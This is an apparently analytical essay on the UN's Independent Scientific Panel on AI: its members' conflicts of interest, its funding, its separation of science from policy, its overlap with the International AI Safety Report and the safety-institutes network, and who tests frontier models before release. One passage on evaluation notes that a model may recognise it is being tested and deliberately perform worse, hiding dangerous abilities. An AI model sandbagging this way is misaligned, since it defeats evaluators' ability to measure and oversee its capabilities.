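Five of the panel's members work for large companies that develop or sell AI. Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops AI models.

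The UN says panel members must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They also serve as "experts on mission", a UN legal status for which each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules should deal with hidden interests and direct orders, but they do less about the ordinary problem that people tend to know and think well of their own employer's products.

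In its chapter on the uses of AI in society, for example, the panel reports that an AI healthcare assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It names neither product. Its source is a trade-magazine article about a health assistant that runs on GigaChat, the AI model of Sberbank's group. There is no evidence that Neznamov wrote or requested the passage, and the figure may be right. But readers can't tell that the product comes from a member's employer unless they look up the reference. The panel could easily require members' affiliations to be stated next to such claims.

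Excluding company employees would not remove the companies' influence, because so much of the evidence comes from them. The panel points out that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Its account of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, draws on Anthropic's announcement and on an article by Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The Safety Report is limited by the same dependence on company evidence.

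Money is a second possible source of influence. The UN panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic funder, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. It doesn't list the amounts with the names. The donors have no formal say in the findings, but the panel relies on voluntary gifts, so it has to keep them willing to give. The Safety Report depends more heavily on one government, Britain, which supplies much of its secretariat. Bengio has written that it was important to him that the British government agreed to the writers' "complete independence".

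The UN also has interests of its own. The panel assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. It suggests that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help", and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks with AI developers. These remarks are mild, and the members may simply believe them, but they seem out of place in a scientific assessment because the UN would benefit.

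The need for consensus also affects the content. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", so that the report is the minimum they all accept. This makes its warnings harder to dismiss, but it also hides how many members would have gone further, and on which points. According to the report's disclaimer, no member necessarily endorses every point, but the disclaimer doesn't identify the disputed ones.

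#### Bengio's case for keeping science and policy apart

At the launch, an AFP reporter compared the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science. She said the IPCC had spent decades describing the problem and it hadn't worked, and she asked whether the AI panel shouldn't make recommendations.

Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary. People who had seen that process had advised the UN panel to keep the science separate and leave policy to the Global Dialogue. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions could be used "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

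The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The UN instead adopted an arrangement in which the panel's findings need no outside approval. This is probably the better choice for a panel that the United States already regards as overreach, because official footnotes would have let governments continue their disputes in the report.

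The separation has a drawback, however. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. Bengio and Ressa both answered that recommendations were not their job.

They do not always keep to this. The panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. Ressa told the same briefing that the report was "very firm" on the need to regulate the systems behind online persuasion instead of policing individual posts. Both positions are defensible, but they are policy positions, which by Bengio's own argument belong to the Global Dialogue.

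## Duplication or division of labour among the panel, the report and the safety institutes

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap because both review published research. The safety institutes test AI models, and both the panel and the report depend on such testing.

### What the institutes can do that a panel cannot

Unlike the UN panel, an institute can put its own questions to a model, repeat a test under different conditions, and check whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a badly designed test.

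The institutes' network finished its first guide for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guide, evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they choose the tests, then keep the settings and scoring rules consistent so that others can compare the results. They should also try to draw out the model's full ability. Otherwise a low score on a hacking test, for example, proves little, because a more persistent user might get more out of the same model.

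Much of this work depends on developers' cooperation. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an institute needs the company's help to test one before release or to look inside it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of a tool that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if the developer gives them unusually deep access. Even then, the model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, which makes dangerous abilities harder to find.

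### The institutes' network and the UN

According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members.

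Its work is technical. In July 2026 three member institutes published papers on problems that evaluators face:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, not just the model inside it.
- Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods, but should hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
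- France's advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision their results could change.

The UN panel had made a closely related point earlier that month, writing that evaluators should examine the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. The panel identified the need, and the Singaporean institute worked on how to meet it. This division of labour is sensible, but there is no sign that anyone planned it.

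There appears to be no public record of a formal link between the network and either ODET or the UN panel. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American account of the network's work, does not mention the UN, and neither does AISI's account. The panel's July report used a version of the network's old name seven months after the network was renamed.

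The existing connection between the UN and the safety institutes is through the Safety Report, where AISI provides part of the secretariat and the UN nominates an adviser. This gives UN officials some insight into the institutes' thinking, but no say in what the institutes test and no right to see the results.

The UN panel suggests that national and regional safety institutes may help countries build the capacity to govern AI. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel mentions a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. An institute in the region would be more likely to test for this than one in London.

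The panel is more critical of the network. It lists the network with the AI summits, standards bodies and industry groups as places where developers, governments and scientists can talk, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggests that a UN platform could complement them with continuous talks open to every country. "Thematic" and "partial" are fair descriptions of a ten-member network that works on evaluation. "Ad hoc" is too harsh, since the network has a coordinator and published joint work in both February and July 2026. The proposed platform would be a place to talk and would not replace the institutes' testing.

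### The 2024 argument for two reports

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) made the most detailed case for having both a UN report and a separate one. It followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in July 2024. At that time the Global Digital Compact was still a draft, and only the interim Safety Report had come out.

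Ideally, they wrote, an assessment would appear at least once a year, meet high scientific standards, cover every important issue and win governments' acceptance. They argued that these aims conflict:

1. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate the many countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, possibly including China and France. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about.
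2. Peer review makes evidence more reliable, but much of the important new research on AI appears without it. Companies also keep much of the latest data to themselves.
3. Governments accept findings more readily if they have helped to write them, but their involvement slows the work and can water it down. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

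They concluded that no single organisation could do all of this in one process, and recommended two.

The UN would write a broad report with governments, over a cycle of several years. The model was the IPCC, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line and the process usually takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues accepted the delay because they thought officials who had argued over the evidence together would be more likely to act on it.

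A separate body would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI only, with independent academics in control of the text. This was essentially the Safety Report with a permanent home and more countries involved. The paper rated three possible hosts:

| Host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
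| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

To connect the two reports, the UN could sign a memorandum with the host and formally request the yearly report as an input to its own. The two sides could also give each other observer status, hold joint events and share experts or staff. But Pouget and colleagues did not want the ties to be too close. Waiting for the UN would slow the independent report. If the UN relied on that report alone for its account of advanced AI, some countries might feel excluded and reject the result.

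### What the UN chose

Robert Trager, one of the paper's main contributors, returned to the subject in April 2025, after negotiators had circulated a first draft of the UN resolution. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) outlined a single process meant to produce a yearly report and secure governments' backing. It proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, supported by four working groups. The group on capabilities and risks would draw on the safety institutes' work.

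A council of 40 elected states would then have approved the experts' report. The council could also have changed the text by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, which would have given it much more power than a council that could only add footnotes. This would have avoided the weakness of the IPCC's consensus rule, which lets a single government block a report.

The General Assembly did not adopt this plan or the IPCC model. It gave the 40 seats to experts instead of states, let company employees serve, and gave governments no vote on the text. This is close to a design that Pouget and colleagues had considered and advised against. Their example was the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments can comment on but do not approve. They thought this worked for radiation because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics and safety standards.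 They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process for AI might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

The panel's first report bears out only part of this warning. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so it did not play down the risks, though it had little room to examine them in depth. The warning about legitimacy was better founded, because governments have not had to accept the panel's findings and can ignore them.

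Even so, the UN probably chose better than the 2024 paper advised. An IPCC-style cycle that began with the panel's first meeting in March 2026 would end between 2031 and 2033. The panel found that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A report that took five years would describe models that hardly anyone still used. Line-by-line approval would also have let the United States, which opposes the panel, delay any sentence.

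The paper's advice on the Safety Report has held up better. Pouget and colleagues wanted the British-led process to continue until something could replace it, and it has continued, though it still has no permanent host. The network now looks like a weaker candidate for that role than in 2024, when they rated it strong on resistance to political disputes. According to NIST, the United States takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China would be unlikely to trust a report from a host with that purpose.

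### Does the UN panel fill a gap?

The United Nations denies in its FAQ that the panel duplicates existing work. It says the panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses" and provides continuing assessments, "unlike one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The FAQ does not name the Safety Report, and its short biography of Bengio does not mention that he chairs the report.

The Safety Report had already appeared three times before the UN panel first met, so calling it "one-off" is wrong. "Time-limited" is closer, because governments originally gave the report a mandate of about a year and no rule requires another edition. The UN panel must report every year, but member states can change its terms in 2027, so its future is not entirely secure either.

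The UN also calls the panel an "early-warning system". This is an odd description because the panel reviews existing research, so somebody else has to find a danger and publish it before the panel can warn of it. An institute testing an unreleased model is much better placed to give an early warning.

The UN panel still has a gap to fill, though more in breadth than in regularity. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues criticised the interim Safety Report for involving only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and for covering risks without benefits. Ireland's representative had complained that its tone was "excessively negative". The UN panel improves on both the range of countries and the coverage of benefits. The UN could better answer the charge of duplication if it named the Safety Report and explained these differences.

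Diplomats were worried about duplication before the panel started work. At a meeting in New York on 5 February 2026 about how to organise the Global Dialogue, participants gave "strong cautions against duplication with existing forums and mandate drift", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). They also identified the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. The institutes' network already works on evaluation methods, so the UN would risk duplicating its work if it tried to develop shared methods itself.

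### One report, two reports, or no UN role

One argument for merging the two reports is that they already share Bengio, several other experts and some of their evidence. Few people understand frontier AI, and the officials who have to read the reports have little time. A merged report would also give every country the same starting point for negotiations. Pouget and colleagues wanted two processes, but thought that if only one were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

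A merged report with the UN panel's broad remit could not examine frontier risks as closely as the Safety Report does. A merger would also expose the Safety Report's work to the UN's political disputes. If member states weakened the panel in 2027, no separate report would remain.

One argument for keeping both reports is that they have already begun to divide the subject, because the Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026. A government can use the Safety Report for detail on dangerous capabilities and the UN panel's report for effects on workers, languages and public services.

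However, this arrangement depends largely on Bengio's judgement and could end when he leaves either post. The UN panel still covers frontier risks, so some duplication remains. The memorandum proposed in 2024 would be an easy remedy. The panel could formally adopt the Safety Report as one of its main sources on frontier risks, check it against other evidence, and use the space saved for subjects the Safety Report leaves out. This seems better than merging the reports or leaving things as they are.

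The United States government objects to any UN role in AI governance. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, the American representative said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations. Eight days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

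Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can regulate anything, so this objection to UN regulation does not apply to them. The more serious worry behind it is about who shapes AI standards. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reports that the White House does not want international organisations to write standards that Russia and China can shape. An official UN account of AI's risks could become a basis for such standards, even if it recommends none.

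The United States accepts some international work on AI. It belongs to the institutes' network, which develops shared evaluation methods, and a State Department official said in June 2026 that coordination on "real-world harms" could be useful. It objects mainly to who takes part and who has authority. A small group of friendly countries can agree on technical methods faster than the UN, but it cannot speak for the countries outside it, whose people use the same models and face many of the same risks. The UN panel gives those countries evidence without giving anyone power over American companies, so the United States has little to lose from it.

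### Who would test a frontier model before its release?

Pre-release testing shows that the UN panel and the Safety Report depend heavily on the institutes, which can do little on their own.

A developer can test its model at any time. A safety institute can do so if the developer gives it access, but most countries have no institute. The UN panel notes that leading developers have started to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds the developers set themselves. No outsider routinely verifies those thresholds.

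The UN panel and the Safety Report can assess published test results, but an institute may have good reason to keep the most dangerous details secret. The panel's reports and the Safety Report also come out too slowly to inform a decision about releasing a single model. The figures in the panel's July report ran only to May. The panel can publish thematic briefs between its yearly reports, but it would still need access to the test results.

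A company decides whether to offer a model unless a government with power over it steps in. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June had also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Other countries had no formal part in the decision about Anthropic's models, although it affected their users too.

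The UN panel launched its report on the day the models came back. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera cited the case when he asked the co-chairs about an international body to examine models before release. They declined to recommend one, though Bengio said that such issues had influenced what the panel chose to investigate. Ressa admitted that the refusal "may sound like a cop-out", according to the United Nations transcript. She said that governments would do the prescribing when they met in Geneva the following week.

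Later in the briefing she called for transparency and pointed to independent assessment of the kind that drugs and aircraft go through, and to national and regional safety institutes. She did not say who should have the power to stop a release. The governments in Geneva did not settle that question either, and none of the four areas of agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs listed in September deals with testing models before release.
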